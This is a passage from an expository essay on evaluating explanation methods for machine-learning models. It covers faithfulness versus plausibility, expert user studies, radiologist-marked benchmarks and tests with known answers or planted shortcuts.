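| Reason for the choice | Share of reasons |
|---|---|
| The method is better in general, because of its theory, stability or more recent publication | 33% |
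| The explanation fits intuition better | 32% |
| LIME and SHAP are suited to tabular data | 23% |

A participant could give the first or the last of these reasons without looking at the two explanations. Only the appeal to intuition uses what the explanations contain, and a domain expert would make the same kind of appeal with more knowledge. Relying on intuition is risky, as one remark in this group shows. A participant noticed that gradient times input marked only age and race as important, and thought this could be a sign of bias in the data. If the network did depend on age and race, an auditor would need that explanation, but participants chose gradient times input least often.

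Krishna and colleagues also asked participants how they handled such conflicts in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered them, seven relied on personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the easiest one to implement. Five described no way of resolving them, and two used a score such as fidelity, which measures how closely an explanation reproduces the model's behaviour. The paper's headline finding, that 86% of respondents used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, therefore refers to 12 of these 14 people.

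These participants were data scientists and researchers, not domain experts, and the study did not require them to know anything about criminal justice, so it can't show how a judge or a parole officer would have chosen. But few participants had a careful procedure for choosing, so relying on an expert would not displace one.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The main objection to letting a domain expert decide is that the user wants to know which explanation is faithful to the model, while the expert judges which one is plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the best-known version of this argument in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They say that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. They conclude that human judgement measures plausibility and should be left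 out of tests of faithfulness. They also reject comparing explanations with answers that people wrote in advance, because an explanation has to account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and a person's idea of how the model should have reasoned is a poor guide to how it went wrong.

The first step is a little too strong, because people can know some facts about a model without understanding all of it. Someone who knows that a credit model never received the applicant's postcode can reject any explanation that mentions it. But the model's developer is more likely than a credit analyst to have this kind of knowledge about the model, so the exception is only a weak reason to ask a domain expert.

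Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation for it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may believe that the model reasoned properly when it did not. They call this possibly the worst case. An explanation that looked absurd would at least have put the judge on guard.

Explanations that help people make better decisions are useful, but better decisions can't show which of two explanations is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the explanation looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

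Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, demonstrate the gap with a sparse linear model trained to recognise handwritten digits. They explained the model by multiplying each pixel's value by its weight, which gives exactly what the pixel adds to the score. They then applied a common test called the Pointing Game, which checks how often the pixel with the highest attribution falls inside a box drawn around the digit. The box stands in for a person's judgement about where the model ought to look. Next, they changed the weights of the top left pixel so that it had the largest attribution for every digit. The model's accuracy stayed at 79.51% and the explanations were still exact, but the pass rate fell from 100% to 0%.

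The change, however, raised the scores of all ten digits equally, so the corner pixel had no effect on which digit the model chose. The pixel helps explain why the score for 7 was high, but not why the model chose 7 over 1. The explanation was still a correct answer to the question it addressed, but it failed when judged against the boxes.

In another experiment, Wang and Wang altered photographs, too slightly for a person to notice, until an untrained VGG-16 image network classified 99.956% of them correctly, up from about 0.1% on the originals. Grad-CAM drew neat heatmaps over the objects when they applied it to a trained copy of the network, but not when they applied it to the untrained one. The untrained network had never learned to recognise objects, so a faithful heatmap would not necessarily highlight them, but someone judging by eye would conclude that Grad-CAM had failed. The heatmaps'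 odd appearance is therefore no evidence against their faithfulness, though the experiment doesn't prove that they were faithful.

Bove and colleagues recommend that developers check faithfulness before anything else, because it is a purely technical task that doesn't need end users. This check would remove unfaithful explanations but would not resolve conflicts between faithful ones.

### An illustration with 100 models

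*Evaluating Explainability* notes that if a classifier relies on patient information in the background of an image, a faithful explanation will match a doctor's outline of the tumour badly. This matters for the proposal to let domain experts decide between explanations.

Suppose a hospital has 100 diagnostic models. Seventy rely on the lesion, and 30 rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the diagnosis in the training data but is medically irrelevant, in this case a hospital's mark on the film. For every model, one explanation method highlights the lesion and another highlights the mark, so exactly one of the two explanations is faithful. A radiologist who knows that lesions matter and marks don't will always pick the explanation that highlights the lesion.

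| Way of choosing | Right about the 70 sound models | Right about the 30 faulty models | Right in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pick the lesion | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Toss a coin | 35 on average | 15 on average | 50 on average |
| Always pick the mark | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The radiologist is right in 70 cases and wrong in all 30 where the model is faulty. Flipping a coin gives fewer right answers overall but catches half of the faulty models.

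The figure of 70% also doesn't measure the radiologist's skill, because it is just the share of models that are sound. If only 20 of the 100 were sound, the same radiologist would be right 20 times. And since the verdict is the same for all 100 models, it can't help anyone tell them apart. The chance that a given model is sound is 70% both before and after the radiologist speaks.

A sensible radiologist might instead see a heatmap centred on the hospital's mark and ask for the model to be investigated, which would be far more useful than choosing between the two heatmaps. But in the illustration, one of the two heatmaps shows the mark for every model, so this radiologist would ask for 100 investigations, 70 of them unnecessary. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) tested how an explanation's faithfulness and its agreement with medical knowledge affect the trust of real doctors and students.

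### When the model reasons soundly

The expert's verdict becomes informative if there is separate evidence that the model reasons soundly. In the illustration, the chance that the radiologist's pick is faithful equals the share of sound models. If other tests had raised that share to 98%, the pick would be right 98% of the time. Wang and Wang set out the possible outcomes in a table, which in slightly different words looks like this:

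| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The model reasons as people expect | Looks right | Looks wrong |
| The model reasons in some other way | Looks wrong | Could look right or wrong |

In the first row, judging by plausibility gives the correct answer. But we can't interpret the expert's verdict without knowing which row applies, because an explanation that looks wrong may be an unfaithful account of a sound model or a faithful account of a faulty one. Wang and Wang argue that a mismatch between an explanation and prior knowledge should count against the model, not the explanation. Their own table doesn't support this as a general rule, because the explanation may be at fault.

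Even the first row oversimplifies. An edge detector, a program that traces the outlines of objects, will produce plausible heatmaps for an image model that is sound, without using the model. Wang and Wang mention such programs. An expert can therefore separate two explanations only if one of them looks wrong.

High accuracy on data from the same hospital is not enough to show that the model is sound, because the mark predicts the diagnosis there too. The participants in the COMPAS study knew that they should treat the prediction as correct, but a model can make a correct prediction for a bad reason. Better evidence would be that the model performs just as well on films from hospitals that don't use the mark, or that its output stays the same when the mark is covered. But covering the mark already largely shows which heatmap to believe, so more direct evidence of soundness leaves less for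 the expert to settle.

Some conflicts will remain, because a sound model can often reason in more than one way. Even a loan officer who knew Pratama and Tseng's credit model was sound might have rejected the low rank it gave to a past default. *From Plausible to Actionable* similarly criticizes plausibility tests because they usually compare an explanation with a single human one, although several may be valid.

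A survey of experts can also identify the better method in general, but only for someone who already knows that most of the models are sound. Suppose one of the hospital's two methods is always faithful and the other never is. If 70 of the 100 models were sound, the radiologist would prefer the faithful method for those 70, and the hospital would choose correctly by adopting the method the radiologist preferred more often. If only 30 were sound, the same rule would select the unfaithful method.

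### When the explanation is a claim about the world

The objection assumes that the user wants to learn about the model, but many users want to learn about the world. A company may train a model to predict which customers will leave, and then read the SHAP values to find out why they leave. It would then be comparing explanations with the ground truth about the data, which a domain expert knows something about. In the 30 faulty cases, the radiologist who picked the lesion was right about the disease, even though the choice was wrong about the model.

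In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that 42.5% read the explanations as evidence about the data. One paper, for example, treated SHAP values as a sign of which smartphone features customers prefer. The rate was 16.1% among the 56 papers in leading journals, which implies about 54% among the other 125.

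Whether explanations can support such claims is a separate question. Wang and colleagues tested it on 81 simulated datasets of 5,000 cases each. They wrote the process that generated the outcomes, so they knew the true effect of every feature. They varied the number of features, how strongly the features were correlated, and the number of curved effects and interactions. For each dataset, they trained many models, kept the best one, and scored SHAP and LIME on its five most important features.

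They used two scores. Direction alignment is the share of small changes to a feature for which the explanation gives the same direction of effect as the true process, so guessing would score about 0.5. Strength alignment is the rank correlation between the features' importance in the model and their importance in the true process.

On average both methods did well, and SHAP recovered directions better than LIME. But for some datasets LIME's direction alignment fell to about 0.5, which is chance level, and SHAP's strength alignment also fell to about 0.5, which is well above chance for a rank correlation. More accurate models gave better explanations, and each five-point rise in accuracy went with a rise of about 0.10 in SHAP's direction alignment. Even so, in one dataset, models within three percentage points of each other in accuracy ranked the same feature anywhere from first to eleventh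 out of 20. Strong correlation between features harmed the explanations most.

The study is less useful for choosing between the two methods. Wang and colleagues computed the true order of importance by applying SHAP to the true process when grading SHAP, and LIME when grading LIME. Both methods could then score perfectly and still rank the features differently, so the strength scores can't show which of two conflicting rankings is closer to the truth. They measure how much of the error comes from the model having learned something other than the true process.

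No experts took part, but the results suggest where one could help. A user usually can't tell whether their dataset is one of the bad ones, but an expert who knows that a price rise reduces sales would notice an explanation with the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an expert. They trained ten models of similar accuracy on each dataset and measured how well the models' SHAP rankings agreed. This agreement correlated with strength alignment at 0.79, compared with 0.70 for LIME. For direction, the correlations were only 0.33 and 0.22, so the check is much weaker on signs, where an expert is most likely to have firm knowledge.

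An expert can judge an explanation only against what they already know. If a feature is well known to raise the outcome, the expert can reject an explanation that gives it the wrong sign, but nobody needed the explanation to learn the direction. If the direction is unknown, the expert has no better grounds than anyone else for preferring one explanation. Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they keep whichever explanation agrees with the accepted theory and then cite it in support of that theory.

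Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. They cite a study that used SHAP to find features that might affect restaurant survival, then estimated their causal effects with a separate technique, causal forests. An expert could reasonably decide which of the features SHAP found were worth testing, since a wrong choice at that stage would lead to a wasted test or a missed lead rather than a false conclusion.

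## Do experts pick the faithful explanation, and what else can they be asked?

The illustration with 100 models assumed that a radiologist always favours the heatmap that fits medical knowledge. Real doctors might be more careful, especially if someone told them how faithful each heatmap was. Tessa Han, Yasha Ektefaie and colleagues tested this in *Is Ignorance Bliss?* with 22 doctors and 22 computer science students.

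### Doctors, students and butterflies

The participants judged imaginary models on three tasks: telling male monarch butterflies from females, monarchs from viceroys (a similar species), and pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. To control who was an expert, the researchers taught only the students to tell the sexes apart, and taught both groups to tell the species apart. They taught neither group about X-rays, so the doctors were the experts on that task.

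Each task had four images. Participants classified each image, then saw a heatmap that supposedly explained a model's prediction. The researchers had drawn the heatmaps by hand, over either the relevant part of the image or an irrelevant one. Each heatmap came with an invented faithfulness score, either very low (such as 0.05) or very high (such as 0.95). The score stood for the share of altered copies of the image on which the explanation and the model give nearly the same output. Participants then rated the model from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). They knew that each image involved a different model and that every model was 97% accurate.

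The table shows how much the average rating rose when one property of the explanation changed. An asterisk marks a result that the paper reports as significant after correcting for its 36 tests.

| Change in the explanation | Doctors, X-rays (experts) | Students, X-rays (laypeople) | Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | Doctors, butterfly sexes (laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implausible to plausible, both faithful | 1.81* | 0.23 | 1.50* | −0.10 |
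| Implausible to plausible, both unfaithful | 1.11* | 0.00 | 1.05* | 0.25 |
| Unfaithful to faithful, both plausible | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Unfaithful to faithful, both implausible | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.80* |

The experts trusted plausible explanations more. The same happened with the two butterfly species, where everyone was an expert. Plausibility raised ratings by 0.95 to 1.63, while faithfulness never changed them by more than 0.30. Laypeople tended to follow the faithfulness score, but only one of their four differences was significant. It came from the doctors, who relied on the score when they knew nothing about butterflies and much less when they could judge the heatmap themselves. The pattern therefore seems to depend on what people know about the task rather than on their profession.

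The paper concludes that laypeople are right to attend to faithfulness and that expertise introduces a bias. But the participants were rating models, and a doctor is right to reject a model when a faithful heatmap shows that it relies on an irrelevant part of the image. The largest difference in the table, 1.81, may therefore mostly reflect good judgement rather than bias.

When a heatmap's faithfulness score was only 0.05, the doctors still rated the model 1.11 points higher if the heatmap looked plausible, even though a heatmap with that score is almost no evidence about the model. They did give the score some weight, since they rated models with plausible heatmaps 0.82 points lower when the score was low. That difference just missed significance (p = 0.0026, against a threshold of 0.05/36 = 0.0014, which the paper misprints as 0.0001), but with so few doctors a real effect could easily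 miss it.

The laypeople's behaviour wasn't clearly right either. Someone who can't tell whether a heatmap covers the right area learns little about the model from hearing that the heatmap is faithful.

The exact significance levels deserve some caution. The paper says it kept only laypeople who misclassified all four images, as about one in 16 would by guessing, but its averages for the X-rays seem to include all 22 students. It also lists the same two test statistics for the doctors on the X-rays as for one group on the butterfly species, although the averages differ, so one pair is probably a copying error.

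Judging by the averages, doctors in the study rated a model with a plausible but unfaithful heatmap about one point above a model with an implausible but faithful one. This makes sense as a rating of the models, because the one with the implausible heatmap is visibly faulty and the other may be fine. The doctors never chose between two explanations of the same model, where preferring the unfaithful one would be a mistake.

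### Law students and a biased bail model

A plausible explanation can hide a fault that experts would recognise at once. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) demonstrated this in *How do I fool you?* with 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 reported some familiarity. They first asked the students which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include earlier jail terms and missed court dates.

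The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race, gender and other facts to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend, and ignoring jail terms and missed court dates. They wrote it as a list of if-then rules so that participants could read it, and produced three explanations in the same form. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one explanation, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

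| What the student saw | Race and gender appear | Jail terms and missed court dates appear | Agreement with the model's outputs | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each group had only about ten people, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 10% and 88% is too large to attribute to chance. The participants' written reasons were also mainly about whether race and gender appeared. The participants were students, not practising judges, but more legal experience would have done little to help them see what an explanation left out.

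Explanations 1 and 3 could agree with the model so closely because other facts about a defendant are correlated with race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove the point with two features that always have the same value. The model checks whether the second is at least zero, and the explanation applies the same test to the first. Their outputs always match, even though the explanation uses the wrong feature. A dishonest provider could exploit this, but a method that favours familiar features could produce the same result by accident.

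The students who saw Explanation 2 rejected the model about as often as those who read the model itself. Once they had the relevant fact, they could use their legal knowledge to judge the model well, but not to check the explanation.

### Radiologists' markings as a standard

Researchers can also ask radiologists to mark the disease on an X-ray, then measure how well each heatmap matches the markings. This uses the experts' knowledge without asking for their opinion on any explanation. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) had two radiologists outline ten kinds of finding as the reference. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, to show how well a person would score. The researchers measured how much the outlines overlapped, and also counted a hit when a heatmap's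 peak or a radiologist's chosen point fell inside the reference outline.

All seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM, generally the best of them, did significantly worse on five of the ten findings by overlap and on seven by hits. Its average shortfall was about a quarter by overlap and somewhat more by hits. It did worst on findings that were small, had complex shapes, or appeared in several places. Heatmaps from newer networks are still less accurate than radiologists. On 520 of these findings, Chapagai and colleagues recorded a Grad-CAM hit rate of 57.5% on their convolutional network and 38.1% on their vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists.

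A mismatch may mean that the heatmap misrepresents the model, or that the model relies on something other than the disease. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which. The heatmap may also be too coarse. Their model was very good at recognising tubes, pacemakers and other devices (0.969, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but Grad-CAM's peak landed on the device only 36% of the time. Grad-CAM computes a coarse grid and enlarges it to fit the X-ray, so its peak could easily fall just beside a thin tube.

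Building the explanation into the model can rule out an unfaithful heatmap. *MedicalPatchNet*, a chest X-ray model from 2026, scores separate patches of the image and combines those scores into its diagnosis, so its heatmap shows the scores behind the diagnosis. It was about as accurate as a comparable ordinary network on these findings, but its hit rate was well below the radiologists'. Because the diagnosis is calculated from the patch scores, the lower hit rate isn't evidence that the heatmap is unfaithful.

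A good match is ambiguous too. The heart is in roughly the same place on every chest X-ray, so a heatmap can mark an enlarged heart correctly without depending on the image. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew a box around the main region of each heatmap, then moved the box to a position unrelated to the finding. For enlarged hearts, a box in a fixed place met the lenient standard every time. The original boxes from two standard methods did clearly better than the moved ones on only two to four of the seven other findings. Radiologists' boxes passed the same test on four to seven of the seven or eight findings examined, so the test isn't impossibly strict.

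Qiu also built a new heatmap by multiplying the classifier's own map by one from a second network, which highlights anything unusual compared with other patients. The new heatmap matched the radiologists' markings better than either standard method. Its box overlapped the reference by at least a tenth for 60% of findings, compared with 53% and 48% for the standard methods. But it was the least faithful of the three when Qiu covered parts of the image and recorded how the classifier's output changed. The second network helps to locate the disease, but the classifier never uses it. Choosing the method that best matched the markings would therefore have meant choosing the least faithful one.

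Some researchers ask clinicians to rate heatmaps directly, without using markings. In a review of 100 heatmaps for *PulmoX-Net*, another chest X-ray model from 2026, clinicians rated their plausibility at an average of 4.39 out of 5 and judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected area. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the review can't show whether clinicians would have rated heatmaps for wrong predictions any lower.

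Chapagai and colleagues did include wrong predictions, although they judged plausibility by their measure of concentration on the chest rather than by asking radiologists. Heatmaps for wrong findings were usually as plausible as those for correct ones. At two hospitals in Vietnam, 56.6% of the convolutional network's reported findings were false. Keeping only the half with the most plausible heatmaps reduced this to 50.3%, while keeping the half in which the model was most confident reduced it to 42.1%. At the hospital that supplied the training data, selecting by plausibility slightly raised the share of false findings, from 63.6% to 64.8%.

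### How far experts differ among themselves

Markings can serve as a standard only if experts agree on them. The Saporta study's two groups of radiologists had the same instructions and knew which findings were present, but Qiu found that the second group's outlines typically covered only 68% of the area of the first group's. This difference affects the results of the moved-box test. The second group passed on seven of eight findings when Qiu scored it against the first, while the first group passed on four when scored against the second.

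Grad-CAM even matched the reference outlines better than the second group of radiologists did on two findings, both areas where the lung has lost air or filled with fluid. The borders of these findings may be so vague that two careful people draw them differently, which is more plausible than a coarse heatmap locating them better than a radiologist.

Radiologists also differ in where they look. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) used eye tracking on 91 chest X-rays. The similarity between one radiologist's gaze map and the average of the others was 0.632, well above the 0.19 to 0.44 for Grad-CAM. But all radiologists look at the middle of an X-ray a lot, and after a correction for this, the similarity between them fell to 0.028, or almost none. Radiologists also look at healthy areas to rule things out, so different gaze maps don't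 necessarily mean that they disagree about what matters. Gaze maps would still be a poor standard for deciding between two heatmaps.

*Unifying VXAI* also cites studies in which people's ratings of the same explanation changed with the task and with their cultural background. A hospital that lets one radiologist choose an explanation may therefore get a different one than a colleague would have chosen. Asking several radiologists would show how much they differ, but the majority could still be wrong about the model, because they would all be judging by the same medical knowledge.

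### Three levels of evaluation

Experts could do more than choose between explanations. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) divide tests of explanations into three levels.

| Level | Who takes part | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Usually domain experts | They do the real task, or part of it, with the help of the explanation |
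| Human-grounded | Usually laypeople | They do a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output |
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Researchers compute a score that stands in for quality |

They put the choice between two explanations at the middle level, as a basic check of whether an explanation looks right. A hospital that asks a radiologist to choose is therefore using an expensive expert for a test that laypeople could take. Tests at the top level measure results, such as how many errors people find, and an important comparison is with how much a human explanation would help. These tests take time and money, and the two lower levels can save some of both, but only if researchers first show that success in the simpler test predicts success in the real task.

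In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues criticise studies that ask participants which explanation is "better" without stating a purpose. An engineer looking for a bug needs an accurate explanation, while someone using a model's advice may accept a slightly less accurate one if it is shorter. The two could prefer different explanations even if they agree on all the facts.

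### Predicting what the model will do

In one of the human-grounded tests, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. In another, they say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. Researchers can check the answers by running the model, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the explanation.

The earlier product model, f = x₁ × x₂, outputs 6 at (2, 3). Suppose one participant receives the slopes, 3 and 2, and another receives the Shapley values relative to a baseline of (0, 0), which are 3 and 3. Both have to predict the output after a change to the inputs.

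| Change to the input | Prediction from the slopes | Prediction from the Shapley values | True output |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ goes to 0 | 6 − 3 × 2 = 0 | 6 − 3 = 3 | 0 |
| Both go to 0 | 6 − 3 × 2 − 2 × 3 = −6 | 6 − 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 |

The slopes give the right answer to the first question, and the Shapley values give the right answer to the second. So a prediction test can favour either method, depending on which changes the researchers ask about. They should ask about the changes that matter to users.

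Domain knowledge can distort the results of this test, because a radiologist may predict the correct diagnosis instead of the model's. The test should include cases the model gets wrong and a comparison group that sees no explanation. Otherwise, a radiologist who knows a lot about lungs could score well with a useless heatmap.

Liao and colleagues cite research in which success at prediction was a poor guide to success in real tasks, because prediction tests don't capture what users need explained or how they process the explanation. A doctor who receives advice from a model, for instance, mainly needs to know when that advice is likely to be wrong. For that purpose, Liao and colleagues suggest testing whether people can use the explanation to tell which predictions are uncertain.

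### Finding a planted fault

Researchers can also build a model with a known fault, give each group explanations from a different method, and count how many people in each group find the fault. The law student experiment can be read as such a test, although its purpose was to mislead. About nine in ten of those who saw Explanation 2 refused to deploy the biased model, while nearly nine in ten of those who saw Explanation 3 would have deployed it. Explanation 2 was far better by this measure, even though Explanation 3 fitted the students' idea of a good bail model more closely. The test also used their expertise, since they had to recognise that a bail model shouldn't depend on race.

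A fair test needs both sound and faulty models, so that researchers can count false alarms as well as the faults people find. Otherwise a method that always highlights a shortcut would get a perfect score.

Experts may do better still if they can ask questions. Lakkaraju and Bastani let six more law students request explanations of the bail model, for example of how it treated defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to estimate a rate, but the result is much closer to the 9.1% of students who trusted the model after reading it than to the 88% who trusted it after seeing Explanation 3.

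### Deciding with and without the explanation

At the top level, researchers can give some doctors only a model's prediction and others the prediction with an explanation, then compare their diagnoses. Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly.

| What the doctors see | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Correct decisions |
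|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | 60 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 70 |
| Prediction with an explanation | 76 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 77 |

The explanation improves the total from 70 to 77, but the doctors now catch only one of the model's 20 mistakes. They may have just become more willing to agree with the model, which any persuasive explanation could cause. Researchers should therefore report the two middle columns separately.

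This danger is realistic. *Unifying VXAI* cites evidence that people accept predictions more readily when they come with an explanation, often without examining the explanation carefully. *From Plausible to Actionable* cites two studies in which people often found a language model's explanations of its own wrong answers persuasive. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a systematically biased model.

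A decision test can show which of two explanations helps doctors more, but not which one is faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's invented system with the random punctuation demonstrated.

### Learning from AlphaZero

Researchers can also test whether an expert has learned something from an explanation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess far better than any human by playing against itself. They searched its neural network for concepts that might underlie its plans, representing each concept as a pattern of internal activity that used as few elements as possible.

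They then filtered the concepts in two ways. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that another AI agent with no knowledge of it could learn it and use it to choose moves. It also had to contain information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones. For each remaining concept, the researchers collected chess positions that illustrated it and gave them to four top grandmasters.

All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying its solutions than before. In one position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to the back row to regroup on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. The concepts often departed from traditional chess principles, so a grandmaster who had to judge their plausibility in advance might well have rejected some.

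The evidence is limited because only four players took part, and some of their improvement could have come from practice. The researchers measured whether players found AlphaZero's moves, not whether they won more games, although matching a much stronger player is a reasonable sign of better play. Players could also learn something useful from a concept that doesn't accurately describe how AlphaZero chose its move.

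Schut and colleagues did not compare competing explanations, but others could adapt their design to do so by teaching one group of players with each method and seeing which group improved more on new positions. This would be harder in medicine. There is a reliable way to check whether a chess move was good, but a hospital may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right, and sometimes never finds out.

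### Choosing the question and the reference input

Experts may be most useful before anyone computes an explanation, because they know what its users need, and a software default can't supply that knowledge. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that tasks differ in whether the user wants to understand a single decision or a general pattern, how much time they have, and how much they already know. A doctor knows that a colleague at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while a scientist may be willing to spend days on one.

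An expert can also choose the reference input, which the explanation compares the patient with. In an invented diabetes model, each point of BMI adds 0.01 to the predicted probability. The patient's BMI is 29, the average in the data is 32, and a healthy person's might be 22. The patient's BMI contributes −0.03 compared with the average and +0.07 compared with the healthy person's. Both numbers are correct, but a patient who asks what is raising their risk probably wants the second. A doctor would know this, but an engineer might never consider which reference to use, because the software uses the average by default.

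The choice matters for images too. When Chapagai and colleagues ran LIME, they hid parts of their X-rays by setting the pixels to zero, which makes them black. A radiologist might object that a collapsed lung also looks dark, so hiding part of a healthy lung could add a sign of disease instead of removing information. The radiologist could suggest filling the gap with tissue from a healthy patient's X-ray, and an engineer could then check whether the model treats the result as a normal image.

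The expert should make these choices before seeing the attributions. Otherwise, a doctor who expects a positive attribution for BMI could pick whichever comparison gives one. If the methods in the opening diabetes example disagreed only because they used different reference inputs, having them all use the expert's choice would settle the conflict. If they still disagreed, the cause would be technical, and a doctor is no better placed than anyone else to find it.

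## Can methods be tested where the right explanation is known?

An expert's choice of reference input settles only the conflicts that arise when methods compare the input with different references. For the technical conflicts that remain, engineers can use a known-answer test. Researchers build a dataset or a model so that they know which features drive the output, run each explanation method on it, and measure how closely the attributions match those features. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about medicine or lending, though it often depends on the researchers' opinion about what an explanation should report.

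### Changing one part of the input at a time

To get ground truth about a trained model, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues alter one part of an input at a time and treat the change in the model's output as that part's true importance.

Their tabular test has three features, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. A case belongs to the positive class if

0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6,

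and the researchers trained a neural network to predict the class. To find a feature's true importance, they lowered it by one step and recorded how much the network's output changed. The altered case is still an ordinary one for the network, so the result doesn't depend on how it handles strange inputs.

They also tested images and time series. The images were silhouettes of cartoon birds, and the researchers removed one part at a time, such as a wing or the beak. The training images included birds with missing parts, so the altered images were ordinary inputs too. For the time series, they traced each bird's outline and recorded its distance from the centre at up to 1,251 points.

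The table shows the average similarity between each method's attributions and the true importances, where 1 is a perfect match. Of the three methods not introduced earlier, LORE fits simple decision rules around the input, DeepLIFT passes the difference from a reference input backwards through the network, and RISE hides random parts of the input and records the output.

| Method | Tabular data | Bird silhouettes | Time series |
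|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.980 | 0.378 | Not tested |
| LORE | 0.784 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.642 | 0.380 | Not tested |
| DeepLIFT | 0.636 | 0.380 | Not tested |
| KernelSHAP | 0.601 | 0.342 | 0.007 |
| LIME | 0.560 | 0.293 | 0.442 |
| RISE | Not tested | 0.343 | 0.522 |

The gradient's near-perfect score on tabular data is weak evidence against the other methods, because the test defines the right answer as something close to a gradient. Suppose x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0.5. In the formula behind the labels, lowering x₁ by one step reduces the sum by 0.00006, because the sine curve is flat at its peak, while lowering x₂ by one step reduces it by 0.0028. By this standard, x₂ is about 45 times as important. But lowering x₁ to 0 reduces the sum by 0.5, while lowering x₂ to 0 reduces it by 0.18. Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP used zero as their reference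 input, so they measured something closer to the effect of lowering a feature to 0.

On the silhouettes, the ranking depended on how the researchers measured the match. LIME had the lowest similarity, but it came first on a measure of how well an attribution separates relevant pixels from randomly chosen ones. On that measure, LIME scored 0.932 and KernelSHAP 0.848, while the plain gradient scored 0.500 and Integrated Gradients 0.510, about what random heatmaps would score. LIME and KernelSHAP first divided the picture into regions, which separated the bird from the background, so they were good at finding the bird but not at finding which part of it mattered.

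KernelSHAP probably scored only 0.007 on the time series because of its settings. It treated each point of the outline as a separate feature, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that it missed the strong dependence between neighbouring points. They also gave it a small set of reference inputs to save computing time. The better version of T-SHAP, a variant that works on longer stretches of a series, scored 0.424, so Shapley values themselves don't seem to be the problem.

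### Shapes on cluttered backgrounds

Another approach is to control what a model can learn from its training data. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) did this by pasting circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. Each shape was filled or empty, which gave six classes. Colour, size, angle and position were random. The backgrounds came from the same mix for every class, so they carried no information about the class. Four networks reached about 99% accuracy on backgrounds they had not seen. The researchers concluded that the networks must be using the shapes, and that any attribution to the background is an error.

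The study ran ten attribution methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, Integrated Gradients and several methods related to Grad-CAM, and compared each heatmap with the outline of the shape. Its main purpose was to test which evaluation scores agree with a known answer, rather than to rank the methods.

The argument about the background is strong, but it doesn't show that a network uses the whole shape. A network might recognise a square by one corner, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight only that corner and score lower. Empty shapes are also difficult, because a network has to check the inside of a circle to tell whether it is empty or filled, and the inside of an empty circle is background. If the known answer covers only the circle's outline, a faithful heatmap could score lower for including the inside.

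### Planted shortcuts

Researchers can also plant a feature that the model should not use. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a hypothetical set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on these images would learn to detect the cross.

Before using this as a test, researchers would have to confirm that the model depends on the cross. Suppose they add the cross to 100 healthy X-rays, and the model reports a tumour in 98 of them. They then erase it from 100 X-rays with tumours, and the model misses 97 of the tumours. A heatmap that highlights the lung would then be wrong, even if it looks sensible. If adding the cross changed only 40 diagnoses, the model would also be using other evidence, and the cross alone would not be the right explanation.

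As when people search for a planted fault, researchers also need sound models for comparison, in this case ones trained without the cross.

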